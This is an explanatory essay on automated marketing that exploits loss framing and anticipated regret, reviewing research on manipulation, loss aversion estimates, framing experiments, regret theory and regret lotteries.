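# Automated marketing that exploits regret and loss framing, person by person

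## What these systems are and the ideas they rest on

Automated marketing uses software to decide which commercial message a person receives, when it arrives and how it is worded. Sellers have long played on the fear of missing a bargain. Software can test different wordings of this appeal on thousands of people, record who buys, and send each new person the wording that sold best to similar people. Some wordings emphasize what the person could lose or may later regret not doing. The worry is that a system set to raise sales will end up using such wordings on the people they harm.

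### A shopper and two messages

In an invented example, a shopper puts an €80 pair of running shoes in the basket of an online shop, reaches the payment page and leaves. The shop has offered her 20% off, which would save her €16. An hour later, its software sends her either "Your basket is saved" or "You are about to lose your 20% discount".

Five parts produce that choice. The first is data about the person, including the pages she opened, the hour, what she bought before and which emails she ignored. The second is a stock of messages, here only two, that a copywriter or a language model wrote in advance. The third is a rule for choosing between them. A crude rule sends everyone the message with the better sales record, while a finer one predicts how likely each message is to lead to a purchase among people whose records resemble hers. The fourth is a measured response, such as whether she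 buys within two days. The fifth is an update, in which the software adds her response to its records and adjusts its predictions, so that her behaviour affects what the next shopper receives.

The system's builders choose a quantity for the rule to increase, called the objective. In this shop the objective is purchases. The system doesn't record whether she was glad of the shoes a month later. The sale counts as a success even if the shoes sit in the cupboard, or if she returns them, unless the shop subtracts returns.

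### Loss and regret

Loss framing means describing a choice by what the person will lose or miss, when the same facts could be described as a gain. The gain-framed version of "You are about to lose your 20% discount" is something like "Buy now and save 20%". "Your basket is saved" is not an equivalent because it leaves out the discount. If the discount message sells more shoes than the basket message, the cause could be the loss wording, the news of the discount, or the hint of a deadline in "about to". The shop may not care which it is, but anyone who wants to know whether its system exploits loss framing needs to find out, and cannot learn this from sales figures alone.

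Loss framing is a way of wording a message, and it works on the reader's loss aversion, the tendency to weigh a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. The discount message uses this tendency by presenting the €16 as something the shopper already owns, so that paying full price tomorrow feels like having money taken away. The measured effect varies a good deal with the setting.

Regret also requires a comparison with what one could have done instead. Anticipated regret is the regret a person expects to feel if a choice turns out worse than the alternative. The shopper anticipates regret when she pictures herself coming back tomorrow, finding the shoes at full price and thinking "I should have ordered last night." She could also picture them unworn in the cupboard, which would hold her back, but the message prompts only the first picture. Experienced regret is what she feels after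 the choice, and it need not match what she expected. She may buy to escape a regret that would have passed by breakfast, then regret the purchase when the card statement arrives. The seller can use anticipated regret to influence what she buys. Experienced regret is better suited as evidence of harm, though it is imperfect because people also regret choices that were sensible when they made them.

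Computer scientists also use "regret" as a technical term in work on bandit algorithms, which shift traffic towards better-performing versions of a message while still trying the others. There it means the amount by which an algorithm's results fall short of those it would have had by making the best choice every time. If the best message sells to a share μ* of shoppers, and the message that goes to shopper number t sells to a share μₜ, the total after T shoppers is the sum of (μ* − μₜ) over all of them. Suppose one message sells to 5% and the other to 4%, and the algorithm sends the weaker one to 1,000 people before it settles on the stronger one. The expected shortfall is 1,000 × 0.01, or ten purchases. "Shortfall" is a safer name for this quantity because it leaves "regret" for what people feel. An algorithm may even reduce its shortfall while increasing customers' regret, if the message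 that sells best also leaves the most customers sorry they bought.

### Persuasion, deception, manipulation, exploitation

Most advertising tries to change what people do, and most of it is harmless, so the word "influence" is too broad to identify the harmful kind. In *Online Manipulation*, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) distinguish forms of influence using the example of a car dealer who wants her sales staff to work late. If she argues that summer evenings bring more customers and so more commission, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them, because she gives them reasons or incentives that they can weigh. If she threatens their jobs, she is coercing them, because she leaves them only one acceptable option. If she makes that threat without the power to carry it out, she is deceiving them, because she gives them a false belief.

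On this account, manipulation is hidden influence. The manipulator influences how another person decides without that person's awareness, usually by exploiting a weakness in judgment or emotion. Deception is one way to do this, but a manipulator can also use true statements, by framing them misleadingly or by reminding people of unimportant facts so that they give those facts too much weight.

Two of their examples show why hiddenness matters. Friends who openly parade fine martinis in front of someone who should not drink are tempting her, but the choice remains hers. Other friends, who know that she worries about her weight, quietly post articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. They have manipulated her, even though she ends up doing what she thinks best. Manipulation in this sense therefore wrongs a person by undermining her authorship of her own decisions, even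 if it does her no other harm.

Other philosophers deny that manipulation must be hidden. They point to blatant guilt trips, or to an employee who openly tempts a colleague, a recovering alcoholic, to relapse in order to beat him to a promotion. Susser and colleagues reply that a person who sees what is going on has either been coerced by irresistible pressure or given in to bad reasons. This reply keeps the definition tidy but does little to explain the colleague's case. The dispute matters for marketing because almost everyone knows that a "last chance" email is meant to sell something. If such an email hides anything, it is usually why this person received it at this hour and in these words.

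Exploitation, a different wrong, is influence that works through a predictable weakness of judgment and leaves people worse off by their own considered standards. It can happen openly and without anyone intending it. Because the definition is broader, exploitation is harder to prove. Someone has to show that the influence worked through the weakness, and also what the person would have wanted on reflection. For a shopper, that might mean asking her a month later whether she would rather have her €64 back.

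### One sentence, three deadlines

Suppose the shop now sends "Your 20% discount ends at midnight".

If the discount does end at midnight, the shopper has learned a fact relevant to her decision. She can weigh the €16 discount against the chance that she would not want the shoes after sleeping on it. The prospect of losing the discount may influence her more than it should, but the information is true and she can see who is telling her and why, so this is persuasion, or close to it.

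If a shop tells a shopper that a discount on shoes ends at midnight, and the same discount is back the next morning, the shop has deceived her. This is true even if she ends up loving the shoes, because she ordered that night on a false belief that the shop gave her. Anyone can expose the deception by returning to the site after midnight.

In the third case, the deadline is real and everything in the message is true, but the recipient is a compulsive buyer who has resolved to stop. The system chose her because her bursts of orders at one in the morning and her unopened returns predict that she will buy under time pressure. Checking the deadline would not reveal the problem, which is the choice of recipient. Calo (2014), in *Digital Market Manipulation*, imagines a close parallel in which an obese person who is trying not to snack gets a text from the nearest doughnut shop exactly when he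 is least likely to resist. If the email works on the compulsive buyer as predicted, it exploits her, and she is unlikely to notice because she will naturally assume that everyone with a full basket got the same one.

Whether it is also manipulation is less clear. Susser and colleagues hold that a hidden influence counts as manipulation only if someone intends it to be hidden. But nobody at this shop need have thought about compulsive buyers, because the system can target them through a pattern of late-night orders that happens to predict sales. Susser and colleagues soften the requirement with a category of "manipulative practices", strategies that a reasonable person should expect to result in manipulation. This might cover a firm that runs such a system with purchases as its only objective, despite plenty of warning about where that leads. Their shorter article, *Technology, autonomy,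 and manipulation* (2019), makes targeting part of the definition of online manipulation, whereas in the longer one targeting only makes a hidden influence worse. Both versions clearly cover deliberate exploitation, but the unplanned kind is hard to classify as manipulation, which is a good reason to keep the two ideas separate.

### Loss framing in people's own interest

Loss framing is not bad in itself. A reminder that loyalty points expire on Friday is loss-framed, but it helps someone who has been saving them for a train ticket. Much health and safety communication also uses loss framing to help people. Hanson and Kysar (1999), in *Taking Behavioralism Seriously*, discuss a proposal by the legal scholars Christine Jolls and Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler that regulators word product hazard warnings in terms of losses rather than gains. The three reasoned that people underreact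 to dry statistics, so a more upsetting warning brings their perception closer to the actual risk. Graphic warnings on cigarette packs go further and use fear and disgust. Susser and colleagues still do not consider them manipulative, because the average smoker can easily work out who put them there and why.

Well-meant health campaigns can still backfire. Hanson and Kysar cite research by the psychologists Neil Weinstein and William Klein in which some subjects saw a list of worst-case risk factors or a picture of a high-risk person. These subjects became more optimistic about their own chances, because they now had someone worse off to compare themselves with. A manufacturer of a risky product could use the same material deliberately to produce that optimism. Such messages are therefore hard to judge by their form, because regulators and manufacturers have the same tools and differ in whether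 they gain from people seeing the risk accurately.

### How the idea of exploitation at individual scale developed

Hanson and Kysar, two American legal scholars, started from that difference of interest. They argued that sellers control the setting in which consumers misjudge the dangers of products. They therefore thought their colleagues were wrong to ask whether consumers on the whole overestimate or underestimate those dangers, and to treat the answer as a fixed quantity in economic models. They compared predicting consumers' errors to predicting whether a survey will show framing effects, which depends less on the respondents than on the psychologist who wrote it. The psychologist wants an interesting result and will have worded the questions to get one. Hanson and Kysar called the commercial counterpart "market manipulation", the use of cognitive biases to influence people's perceptions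 and, through them, their behaviour.

Hanson and Kysar's boldest claim was that a firm can exploit biases without knowing the psychological research, because competition selects for whatever sells. Firms that stumble on a profitable bias grow and the others fall behind, until "whether by design or not" the survivors act as if they had read the literature. The worry about automated marketing grew out of this argument. The update step in the basket system selects for what sells within one firm by counting purchases, as Hanson and Kysar expected competition to do across a whole market.

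The argument shows that firms have an incentive to exploit biases, but not that they do so. Hanson and Kysar conceded that no one can say in advance which bias will dominate in a given setting, and they offered their examples as illustrations, not firm predictions. Their second article of the same year supplied evidence from supermarkets, petrol stations, fear-based advertising and, at most length, the cigarette industry. Selection can also work in the customer's favour, because a shop may lose buyers who notice and feel cheated, if they have somewhere else to go.

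Fifteen years later, Calo found that academics had cited the theory widely but officials had hardly used it. One court and no regulators had cited the first article. He suspected that the stakes had been too small, since people might only pay a little extra or buy something on impulse. He expected data to change that. People now reach the market through devices that someone else designed, so a firm can record what they do, adjust every detail of what they see and pick the moment to approach them. A laboratory researcher guesses at a bias and tests it, but a firm doesn't need a theory. It can search millions of transactions for departures from normal behaviour that happened to make it money, then wait for the same conditions to recur. In Calo's invented example, people pay more for silver jewellery after a power cut, and a seller can profit from this without knowing why they do it.

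Good salespeople have always sized up individual customers, and mass advertising has always been systematic. Calo thought the combination was new and called it the "systemization of the personal". He did not object to every use of it, since a website that adapts to a reader's poor eyesight is also systematic and personal. He argued that the law should step in only where the interests of firm and customer clearly diverge, as when a florist raises the price for a buyer who has just had a fight with her spouse. This principle works well for the florist but less well for the running shoes, because the shop wants a sale, the shopper may want the shoes, and their interests diverge only for some of the people who get the message.

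Calo admitted to some speculation. The early signs he cited included a patent application for advertising designed with the help of behavioural economics experts, and a trade in "sucker lists" of vulnerable people. In a published reply, Vladeck (2014) accepted his description of the power of digital marketing but thought some factors might reduce the risks, and that regulators could do more with their existing powers than Calo allowed.

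The account of how these systems work comes from Yeung's *‘Hypernudge’* (2016). A nudge, in the sense that Thaler and Sunstein popularised, steers people predictably without forbidding anything or much changing their financial incentives. Yeung contrasts a speed hump, which slows every vehicle, even an ambulance, with Google Maps, which suggests a route and recalculates from the car's current position if the driver ignores it. Yeung calls this self-adjusting kind of nudge a hypernudge, and analyses it as a control system that repeatedly gathers information, sets a target and changes behaviour. The basket system fits this description closely. Its target is the purchase, and if a shopper ignores the first message, the software records that and may send a different second one.

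According to Yeung, the system refines what a person sees in response to that person's behaviour, sends data back to the firm for other uses, and adjusts to trends across the population. Unlike a speed hump, it can reach millions of people at once with a single change. Yeung concludes that such systems are extremely powerful, and that giving people notice and asking for their consent does not satisfactorily address the concerns they raise. However, the case for their power rests largely on these design features, and a system that constantly updates on weak signals may make many adjustments that barely affect anyone. Only experiments on people can show how much more effective a well-chosen loss message is than a plain one.

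## How strongly loss framing changes what people do

The belief that loss wording sells more than gain wording rests largely on prospect theory, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's 1979 account of how people choose under uncertainty. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or a loss from a reference point, usually what they have now or expect to have, rather than by how rich it leaves them.

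### The value function

The theory gives every gain or loss x a subjective value v(x):

- for gains, v(x) = x^a
- for losses, v(x) = −L(−x)^b

The exponents a and b describe how people's sensitivity to money changes as the amount grows. When they are below 1, each extra dollar matters a little less than the one before. L is the coefficient of loss aversion, which researchers usually write as λ. If a and b are equal, a loss weighs the same as a gain of the same size when L is 1, and twice as much when L is 2.

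In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman estimated these numbers from the choices of 25 graduate students and got 0.88 for both exponents and 2.25 for L. A gain of $20 then has a value of 20^0.88, or about 14, while a loss of $20 has a value of −2.25 × 14, or about −31. The units are arbitrary, so only the ratio between the two values is meaningful.

For the shopper with the running shoes, the €16 discount is worth about 11 if she sees it as a saving and about 26 if she sees it as something she stands to lose. That difference would make "You are about to lose your 20% discount" more than twice as effective as "Buy now and save 20%" only if L is well above 1 for people making small purchases, and if one sentence in an email can change what the shopper regards as already hers. Researchers dispute the size of L, and the evidence that a sentence can change this is even weaker.

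### How large L is

Researchers can't observe L directly, so they infer it from choices. *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset of answers from over 2,000 people, uses a common method. A participant sees a gamble with a 50% chance of losing $6 and a 50% chance of losing nothing, next to a list of fixed amounts that get better for her line by line. The line at which she switches from the gamble to the fixed amount shows how bad the gamble seems to her. She answers similar questions about gains. Once the researchers know how she treats gains and losses separately, they estimate L as the extra weight on losses needed to explain a final choice.

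*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) covers 607 estimates of loss aversion from 150 articles published between 1992 and 2017. It puts the average at 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true average lies between 1.82 and 2.10. That range is narrow because there are so many estimates, and it does not measure how much people differ from one another.

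Other reviews report lower numbers. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists two, one by Neumann and Böckenholt on 33 studies of how consumers choose between brands, and one by Walasek, Mullett and Stewart on 17 studies of financial gambles. The lowest figure comes from Yechiam and Zeif, who re-analysed Brown and colleagues' data. *Mimicry without understanding* (2026), a study of decision biases in language models, lists their result alongside the others.

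To make these estimates easier to compare, the last column of the table shows the least that heads must pay for a coin flip to be worth taking if tails loses $20. These amounts assume that the exponents stay at 0.88 and that people weight each outcome by its actual 50% chance.

| Estimate | Evidence | L | Heads must pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tversky and Kahneman | Choices of 25 students | 2.25 | $50 |
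| Brown and colleagues | 607 estimates from many fields | 1.96 | $43 |
| Neumann and Böckenholt | 33 studies of brand choice | 1.49 to 1.73 | $31 to $37 |
| Walasek, Mullett and Stewart | 17 studies of financial gambles | 1.31 | $27 |
| Yechiam and Zeif | Selected gambles from Brown and colleagues' data | 1.07 | $22 |

Part of the spread in estimates comes from the gambles researchers chose to offer. Brown and colleagues recorded many features of the studies and found that few were strongly related to the size of the estimates. Yechiam and Zeif looked at a narrower set of studies, in which gains and losses were of equal size and came in no particular order. People in those studies gave losses almost no extra weight, and the small difference that remained could have been due to chance.

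The range of amounts can also matter, as Walasek and Stewart showed in earlier experiments. If the possible gains in a study run up to $40 and the losses only up to $20, a $20 loss is the largest loss, while a $20 gain is in the middle of the gains. People may then treat the loss as larger because of its rank among the amounts they have seen, even if they have no general tendency to weigh losses more heavily.

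In 2018, the marketing scholars David Gal and Derek Rucker argued more broadly that loss aversion appears in some settings and not in others, so it can't be the general law that textbooks describe. Collins (2019), in *The case against loss aversion*, points out that inertia explains much of the classic evidence. Someone who declines to sell a mug at a fair price may dread losing it, or may just be leaving things as they are. Collins finds better evidence for loss aversion in risky bets, but mostly where the stakes are material and turning the bet down is not the default.

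Kellen Mrkva and colleagues replied in 2020 that loss aversion varies with circumstances but is real. They found it even for small sums, and less of it among people who knew the product well. Critics answered that the methods in such studies bias results towards loss aversion, so whether it occurs with small sums is still disputed.

In the running-shoe case, the discount is worth only €16, the shopper has bought online many times, and doing nothing leaves her where she was. Several researchers have found loss aversion weak or absent in conditions like these. The brand-choice estimates, which come closest to her situation, suggest an L of about 1.5 to 1.7. Inertia also works against the shop, because she buys nothing unless she acts.

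### Gambles, labels and reasons to act

Even with a reliable value of L, we would not know how well loss-framed messages work, because experiments on "framing" have changed quite different things. The psychologist Irwin Levin and colleagues sorted these experiments into three groups in 1998.

In risky-choice framing, people choose between a certain outcome and a gamble. The best-known example concerns a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme saves 200 of them for certain, and the other has a one-third chance of saving everyone and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Most people prefer the certain programme when the outcomes are described as lives saved, but the gamble when the same outcomes are described as deaths.

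Attribute framing changes how a single feature is described. Levin and Gary Gaeth found that people rated beef labeled 75% lean more favorably than the same beef labeled 25% fat. The negative wording makes the product less attractive, so a seller has no reason to use it.

Goal framing describes the consequences of acting or failing to act. A bank can write "Use this card and gain these benefits" or "If you don't use this card, you lose these benefits". Both sentences recommend the same thing, and neither involves a gamble. Most loss-framed marketing, including the discount email, is goal framing. The disease problem does involve a gamble, so it is poor evidence for this kind of marketing, though marketing advice often cites it.

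The communication scholars Daniel O'Keefe and Jakob Jensen pooled experiments on goal framing in a series of meta-analyses, many of them on health messages. On average, gain and loss versions were almost equally persuasive. This is the most direct evidence on wording, and it fits badly with the idea that losses weigh twice as much as gains. However, an average near zero could hide large effects in opposite directions, with some messages working much better as losses and others as gains. Many of the experiments also measured attitudes and intentions, which people can report without changing what they do.

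### Tests on paying customers

The result most favourable to loss wording comes from Ganzach and Karsahi (1995), *Message framing and buying behavior*, which studied credit card customers who had not used their card for three months. The card company sent some of them a message about what they could gain by using the card, and others a message about what they could lose by not using it. Over the next two months, the share of customers who started using the card was more than twice as high after the loss message as after the gain message, and they also charged more than twice as much. In interviews six months after the first contact, the framing still affected how well customers recalled the message and how persuasive they found it.

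The study is hard to dismiss because it involved actual customers spending their money. But a doubling can mean a rise from 2% to 4% or from 20% to 40%, which would matter very differently to a bank. The customers were also unusual in that they already held the card but weren't using it, so the message could plausibly describe its benefits as something they owned and were wasting.

A later experiment found a much smaller difference. *Can Coupon Holding Duration and Message Framing Increase the Effect of Push Notifications* (Hwang, Son and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with Korea's largest ringtone seller in October and November 2017. A ringtone cost about a dollar and the coupon took 30% off, so it saved buyers about 30 cents. The company notified its app users of a coupon that would expire within 24 hours. It randomly sent each user either a positive message, which stressed the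 benefit of using the coupon, or a negative one, which stressed the loss from letting it expire.

Of the 3,498 people who received the gain message, 176 (5.03%) used the coupon. Of the 3,318 who received the loss message, 207 (6.24%) did. The difference is 1.2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.1 to 2.3 points. At that rate, sending 83 people the loss message instead of the gain message would produce about one extra redemption.

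In the same experiment, when customers received the coupon mattered more than how the notification was worded. Half of them had received their coupon six weeks earlier, and the notification reminded them of it. The others got a new coupon with the notification. Redemption was 7.13% among people who already held a coupon and 4.17% among those who had just received one. The comparison slightly understates redemption of the older coupons, because Hwang and colleagues left out 168 people who had used theirs before the reminder arrived. Holding the coupon for weeks seems to have made its expiry feel more like a loss than any wording did, although the earlier notice may also have given people time to pick a song.

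The two experiments measured card use and coupon redemptions, which don't show whether customers were later glad they bought. The ringtone study counted purchases within 24 hours, so it can't distinguish extra sales from sales that would otherwise have happened the following week.

Research on loan advertising gives a reason not to generalise from either result. *What's Advertising Content Worth?* reports an experiment in which a South African consumer lender randomly varied the content and interest rate of the loan offers it mailed. Content changed how many people borrowed, and there was some evidence that its effect was large even compared with that of price. But the researchers found it difficult to predict which content would work. Hanson and Kysar had conceded a similar difficulty in predicting the effects of biases in general. A firm that wants to know whether loss wording works on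 its own customers therefore has to test it.

### A bag tax and a bag bonus

Supporters of loss framing often cite a much larger effect on grocery shoppers. In *Can Small Incentives Have Large Effects?*, Homonoff (2018) compared two ways of discouraging disposable bags in and around Washington, DC. Some stores paid customers a five-cent bonus for each reusable bag they brought. In January 2012, Montgomery County, Maryland, began charging a five-cent tax on each disposable bag. Either way, a customer who switches from a disposable bag to a reusable one is five cents better off.

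Observers at the exits of 16 stores recorded the bags of 16,251 customers before and after the tax began. In Montgomery County, the share of customers using at least one disposable bag fell from 82% to 40%. The share barely changed in neighbouring Virginia, which had no tax, or in Washington, which had taxed bags since 2010. The bonus had almost no effect. In stores with only the bonus, 82% of customers used a disposable bag, compared with 84% in stores with no incentive.

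Homonoff also considered explanations other than loss aversion. The bonus wasn't randomly assigned, so stores that offered it might have attracted different customers. She therefore made the assumption most favorable to the bonus, that no customer in those stores would have brought a reusable bag without it. Even then, the bonus had less than half the effect of the tax. Publicity was a bigger problem, since 98% of customers knew about the tax but only 52% of those in bonus stores knew about the bonus. Correcting for this roughly doubled the bonus's estimated effect on reusable bag use, to 5.6 percentage points, while the tax's effect was still 33.4 points.

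If loss aversion explained everything that remained, L would be about 5.3, with a plausible range from 3.3 to 14.8. This is far above nearly every other estimate, and Homonoff herself takes it as a hint that other factors contributed. A law may signal that a behaviour is wrong, and people may react strongly when they have to pay for something that used to be free.

The result is also hard to apply to marketing because a shopper who takes one disposable bag pays five cents more under the tax than under the bonus. The tax changes the price, whereas loss framing describes the same facts in different words. Homonoff came closer to testing wording in a survey that asked shoppers, at random, about either a five-cent tax or a five-cent bonus. About 19% said the bonus would definitely influence them, and the figure was 29 percentage points higher for the tax. Those answers were hypothetical, though,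 and the survey still compared two different policies.

### Bonuses that workers can lose

Researchers have tested loss framing more often on workers than on customers, because an employer can word the same pay in two ways. A worker may earn $1 for each unit she produces, or she may start with $100 and lose $1 for each unit she falls short of a 100-unit target. Her pay is the same either way unless she exceeds the target.

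Tanjim Hossain and John List made the idea famous in 2012 with an experiment in a Chinese electronics factory. They told some workers that they would earn a bonus by meeting a weekly target, and others that the bonus was provisionally theirs but would shrink each time they missed the target. Teams produced about 1% more under the loss framing. That is a worthwhile gain for a factory that only had to reword a letter, but it is far less than a doubling. *Framing manipulations in contests* (Hong, Hossain and List, 2015) describes a later factory experiment in which pairs of teams competed for a bonus. The effect of framing depended heavily on how the incentive scheme worked.

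Ferraro and Tracy (2022), in *A reassessment of the potential for loss-framed incentive contracts to increase productivity*, pooled 26 experiments on these contracts. In laboratory experiments, loss framing raised productivity by 0.33 standard deviations (a measure of the ordinary spread between workers), enough to put an average worker ahead of about 63% of those on the gain contract. In field experiments, the effect was 0.02 standard deviations, enough to put an average worker ahead of about 51%.

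Ferraro and Tracy think that small samples and selective publication explain more of the gap than the artificiality of the laboratory does. Small experiments give erratic results, and if researchers and journals mostly publish the impressive ones, the published average comes out too high. When they applied a standard correction for missing studies, the laboratory effect also fell to 0.02. Their new laboratory experiment found an effect of 0.12, and they could detect an effect only among the one in five workers who preferred the loss contract.

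The two customer experiments deserve the same suspicion. Each is a single published study with a positive result, and Hwang and colleagues' result only just reached statistical significance. Firms run such comparisons all the time and have little reason to publish those that find no effect.

Loss framing can also backfire. *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives* (Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank, 2025) reports an experiment with $66 million in bonuses at 294 American car dealerships. The manufacturer paid some dealers their monthly bonuses in advance and took the money back if they missed their targets. The others could earn the same bonuses but were paid afterwards. Dealers paid in advance sold about 4% fewer cars than the others. This evidence is only suggestive, because a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 8% of the time if prepayment made no difference.

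Their explanation is that loss framing motivates people to avoid the loss, but not necessarily by doing what the designer wanted. Each dealer had separate targets for two groups of cars, with a larger bonus for one group. Dealers became less likely to finish just short of the larger bonus, but they sold fewer cars in the other group. Customers can also avoid a loss in more than one way. A shopper told she is about to lose her discount can buy the shoes, decide she never wanted them, or block the shop's emails. None of the published experiments covered here counted the last two responses.

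### Why a large L can produce a small effect

Even if L is 2.25, loss messages could still have little effect, because most people are far from the point where a slightly stronger reason would change what they do.

In Homonoff's model, a shopper brings a reusable bag if the incentive outweighs the bother of remembering it. Before any correction for publicity, her data fit a population in which the bother is worth 56 cents on average, with a standard deviation of 50 cents. A five-cent gain then gets 15.4% of shoppers to bring a bag. If the same five cents felt like a loss and L were 2.25, it would count as about 11 cents, and 18.5% would bring one. The incentive would more than double in felt size, but only about three more shoppers in a hundred would bring a bag. Correcting for the people who hadn't heard of the bonus would widen the gap, but an incentive this small would still be small after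 doubling.

A message also has to change the reader's reference point, and words alone may not do that. If the shopper never thought of the €16 as hers, "you are about to lose" describes an ordinary discount. If one reader in five comes to see the money as already theirs and the rest treat both versions as an ordinary offer, the average weight on the discount is 1 + 0.2 × (2.25 − 1), or 1.25 times that of a gain. The message then has the same effect as if L were 1.25, even though its readers are as loss-averse as Tversky and Kahneman's students. This would explain why a coupon that people had held for six weeks worked better than a change of wording, and why lapsed cardholders responded so strongly.

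Many recipients never open the message. Those who do are reminded of the offer with or without loss wording, and that reminder may account for most of a campaign's effect. Some people dislike the pressure of loss wording and turn away, which offsets some of the gains from others. The average effect of loss wording can therefore be near zero even when it influences some people a lot, though a firm may not be able to identify them in advance.

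Small average effects can still be worth a lot to a large seller. If the ringtone result held for a million customers, loss wording would bring in about 12,000 more sales than gain wording at no extra cost. But a seller would have to send each wording to about 5,700 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size, and Hwang and colleagues' groups had only about 3,400 each. A large platform can get a reliable answer in an afternoon, while a small shop that tries both wordings on a few hundred customers will mostly see random variation.

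## How the fear of regretting a choice changes what people do

Loss wording works best on a reader who already thinks of the discount as hers. Anticipated regret can also influence a reader who doesn't, because it depends on comparing the outcomes of the two choices. A shopper who regards the €16 as the shop's money can still dread paying full price tomorrow and knowing she could have avoided it. How much this dread affects her choice depends heavily on whether she expects to find out what she missed.

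### Regret theory

In 1982 the economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, and separately the decision theorist David Bell, proposed that people judge an outcome partly by what they would have had if they had chosen differently. If the chosen option gives x and the rejected one would have given y, the value of the outcome is

x + R(x − y)

Here x and y are utilities, or how much the person values each result on its own. R is negative (regret) when the rejected option would have been better, zero when the two are equal, and positive when the rejected option would have been worse, which Loomes and Sugden called rejoicing. The person averages these values over all possible outcomes, weighting each by its probability, and picks the option with the higher average.

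Suppose a raffle ticket costs €1.50 and has a 1% chance of winning €100. For simplicity, assume that utility equals euros, that there is no rejoicing, and that missing out on d euros causes regret of d²/100, so missing out on twice as much causes four times the regret. The ticket loses 50 cents on average, so a sensible person who considers only the money would not buy it.

Now suppose the raffle uses her house number, so she will find out whether she would have won even if she doesn't buy a ticket. If she doesn't buy and her number wins, she has missed €98.50, and her regret is 98.5²/100, or about 97. At a 1% chance, that takes 0.97 off the value of staying out. If she buys and loses, she regrets only €1.50, which takes about 0.02 off the value of buying.

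| | Money | Regret | Total | Total if non-buyers never learn the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the ticket | −0.50 | −0.02 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| Keep the €1.50 | 0 | −0.97 | −0.97 | 0 |

With the regret term, she buys the ticket even though she expects to lose money on it. If the organisers assign numbers only to people who buy, she can never learn that she would have won, so she keeps her money.

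The reversal also depends on regret growing faster than the amount missed. If regret grew in proportion to that amount, and she counted the possible regrets for both options, regret would never change which option she preferred.

Direct tests of the theory's predictions have had mixed results, according to *A Theory of Regret Regulation 1.0*, a review by Zeelenberg and Pieters (2007). The review finds better support for the psychological assumptions behind those predictions: people do feel worse about an outcome when the rejected option did better, and they consider that feeling before they choose.

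### Learning what one missed

The psychologists Marcel Zeelenberg, Jane Beattie and colleagues tested how feedback affects choices in *Consequences of regret aversion* (1996). Participants chose between a safer and a riskier gamble, knowing they would learn the result of the one they chose. The experimenters told some participants that they would also learn the result of the safer gamble if they rejected it, and told others the same about the riskier gamble. Both groups tended to choose the gamble whose result they would learn anyway, which kept them from finding out that the other one would have paid more. Fear of regret can therefore push people towards a risk as well as away from one.

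Jeffrey Inman and Zeelenberg found the same pattern in consumer choices. In one scenario, participants made a hypothetical choice between a large, established telephone company and a newer, smaller one. Those who read that a local magazine would review the smaller company's service in its next issue became more willing to risk choosing it, while those who expected a review of the established company became less willing.

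People also give up rewards to avoid finding out that another choice would have been better. Van de Ven and Zeelenberg (2011), in *Regret aversion and the reluctance to exchange lottery tickets*, gave participants a lottery ticket and offered them a bonus to swap it for another. Many refused, even though both tickets were equally likely to win. More accepted when the ticket came in a sealed envelope, because they would never know whether the ticket they had given away had won.

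In auctions, similar information can raise the price. Suppose a bidder values an item at $50, bids $30 and loses. If she learns that the winning bid was $35, she knows that a bid just above $35 would have earned her almost $15. Emel Filiz-Ozbay and Erkut Ozbay showed in a 2007 experiment that people bid more when they knew in advance that losers would learn the winning bid.

Zeelenberg calls the influence of expected feedback "profound" in his review of this research, *Anticipated regret, expected feedback and behavioral decision making*. He ran many of the experiments himself, but other researchers have reported similar effects. Most of the evidence comes from single choices that participants made while paying close attention, which is not how people read marketing emails.

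### The Dutch Postcode Lottery

The Dutch Postcode Lottery works like the raffle example, but across a whole country. It draws a postcode, and everyone there who bought a ticket wins. A Dutch postcode covers only part of a street, so a resident who didn't buy a ticket learns that she would have won, and a neighbour's new car may remind her of it. In an ordinary lottery she wouldn't find out, because she would have no ticket number to check.

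Zeelenberg and Pieters (2004), in *Consequences of regret aversion in real life*, compared the Postcode Lottery with the Dutch State Lottery, which uses ordinary tickets. People expected to feel more regret about not playing the Postcode Lottery. Expected regret also helped predict whether they intended to play the Postcode Lottery, but not the State Lottery. Envy of the neighbours could not explain the effect. These results fit regret theory well, but they are based on what people said they felt and intended. The two lotteries also differ in prizes and advertising, so comparing their sales can't show how much regret adds.

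A person can also create this feedback by always playing the same numbers. Wolfson and Briggs's *Locked into gambling* surveyed 485 people a week before England's National Lottery added a midweek draw. It expected players with regular numbers to be keener on the new draw, because they would find it intolerable to see their numbers come up when they hadn't bought a ticket. If so, the organiser can put pressure on its most loyal players by adding another draw.

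### Regret lotteries in health programmes

Health researchers have used regret lotteries to reward people for losing weight, taking medicine or getting vaccinated. Everyone in the lottery has a number, but only people who have followed the programme can collect a prize. A patient who skips her pills may hear that she would have won $100 if she had taken them.

In 2008, Kevin Volpp and colleagues reported a trial with 57 obese adults. One group entered a daily lottery with a one-in-five chance of $10 and a one-in-a-hundred chance of $100, but could collect only if they were on track with their weight loss. After 16 weeks, this group had lost an average of 13.1 pounds, compared with 3.9 pounds in a group with monthly weigh-ins and no incentive. By seven months, a few months after the payments stopped, the difference was no longer statistically significant.

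That trial can't separate the effect of regret from the effect of money, because the comparison group had no chance of a prize. Later lottery trials were less encouraging. In 2012 Stephen Kimmel and colleagues tested a daily lottery with 100 patients taking the blood thinner warfarin and found no significant overall improvement in the patients' control of their clotting.

The largest test took place in Philadelphia in 2021. Katherine Milkman and colleagues ran three prize draws that only residents vaccinated against Covid-19 could win, and told unvaccinated people whose names were drawn what they had missed. For each draw they picked a postcode area at random and gave its residents half the prizes, which made them 50 to 100 times as likely to win as other people in the city. Vaccinations may have risen slightly in the first area, but the researchers found no overall benefit across the three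 and could rule out an increase of more than about 9%. In Sweden, a guaranteed payment of about $24 raised the vaccination rate by around four percentage points.

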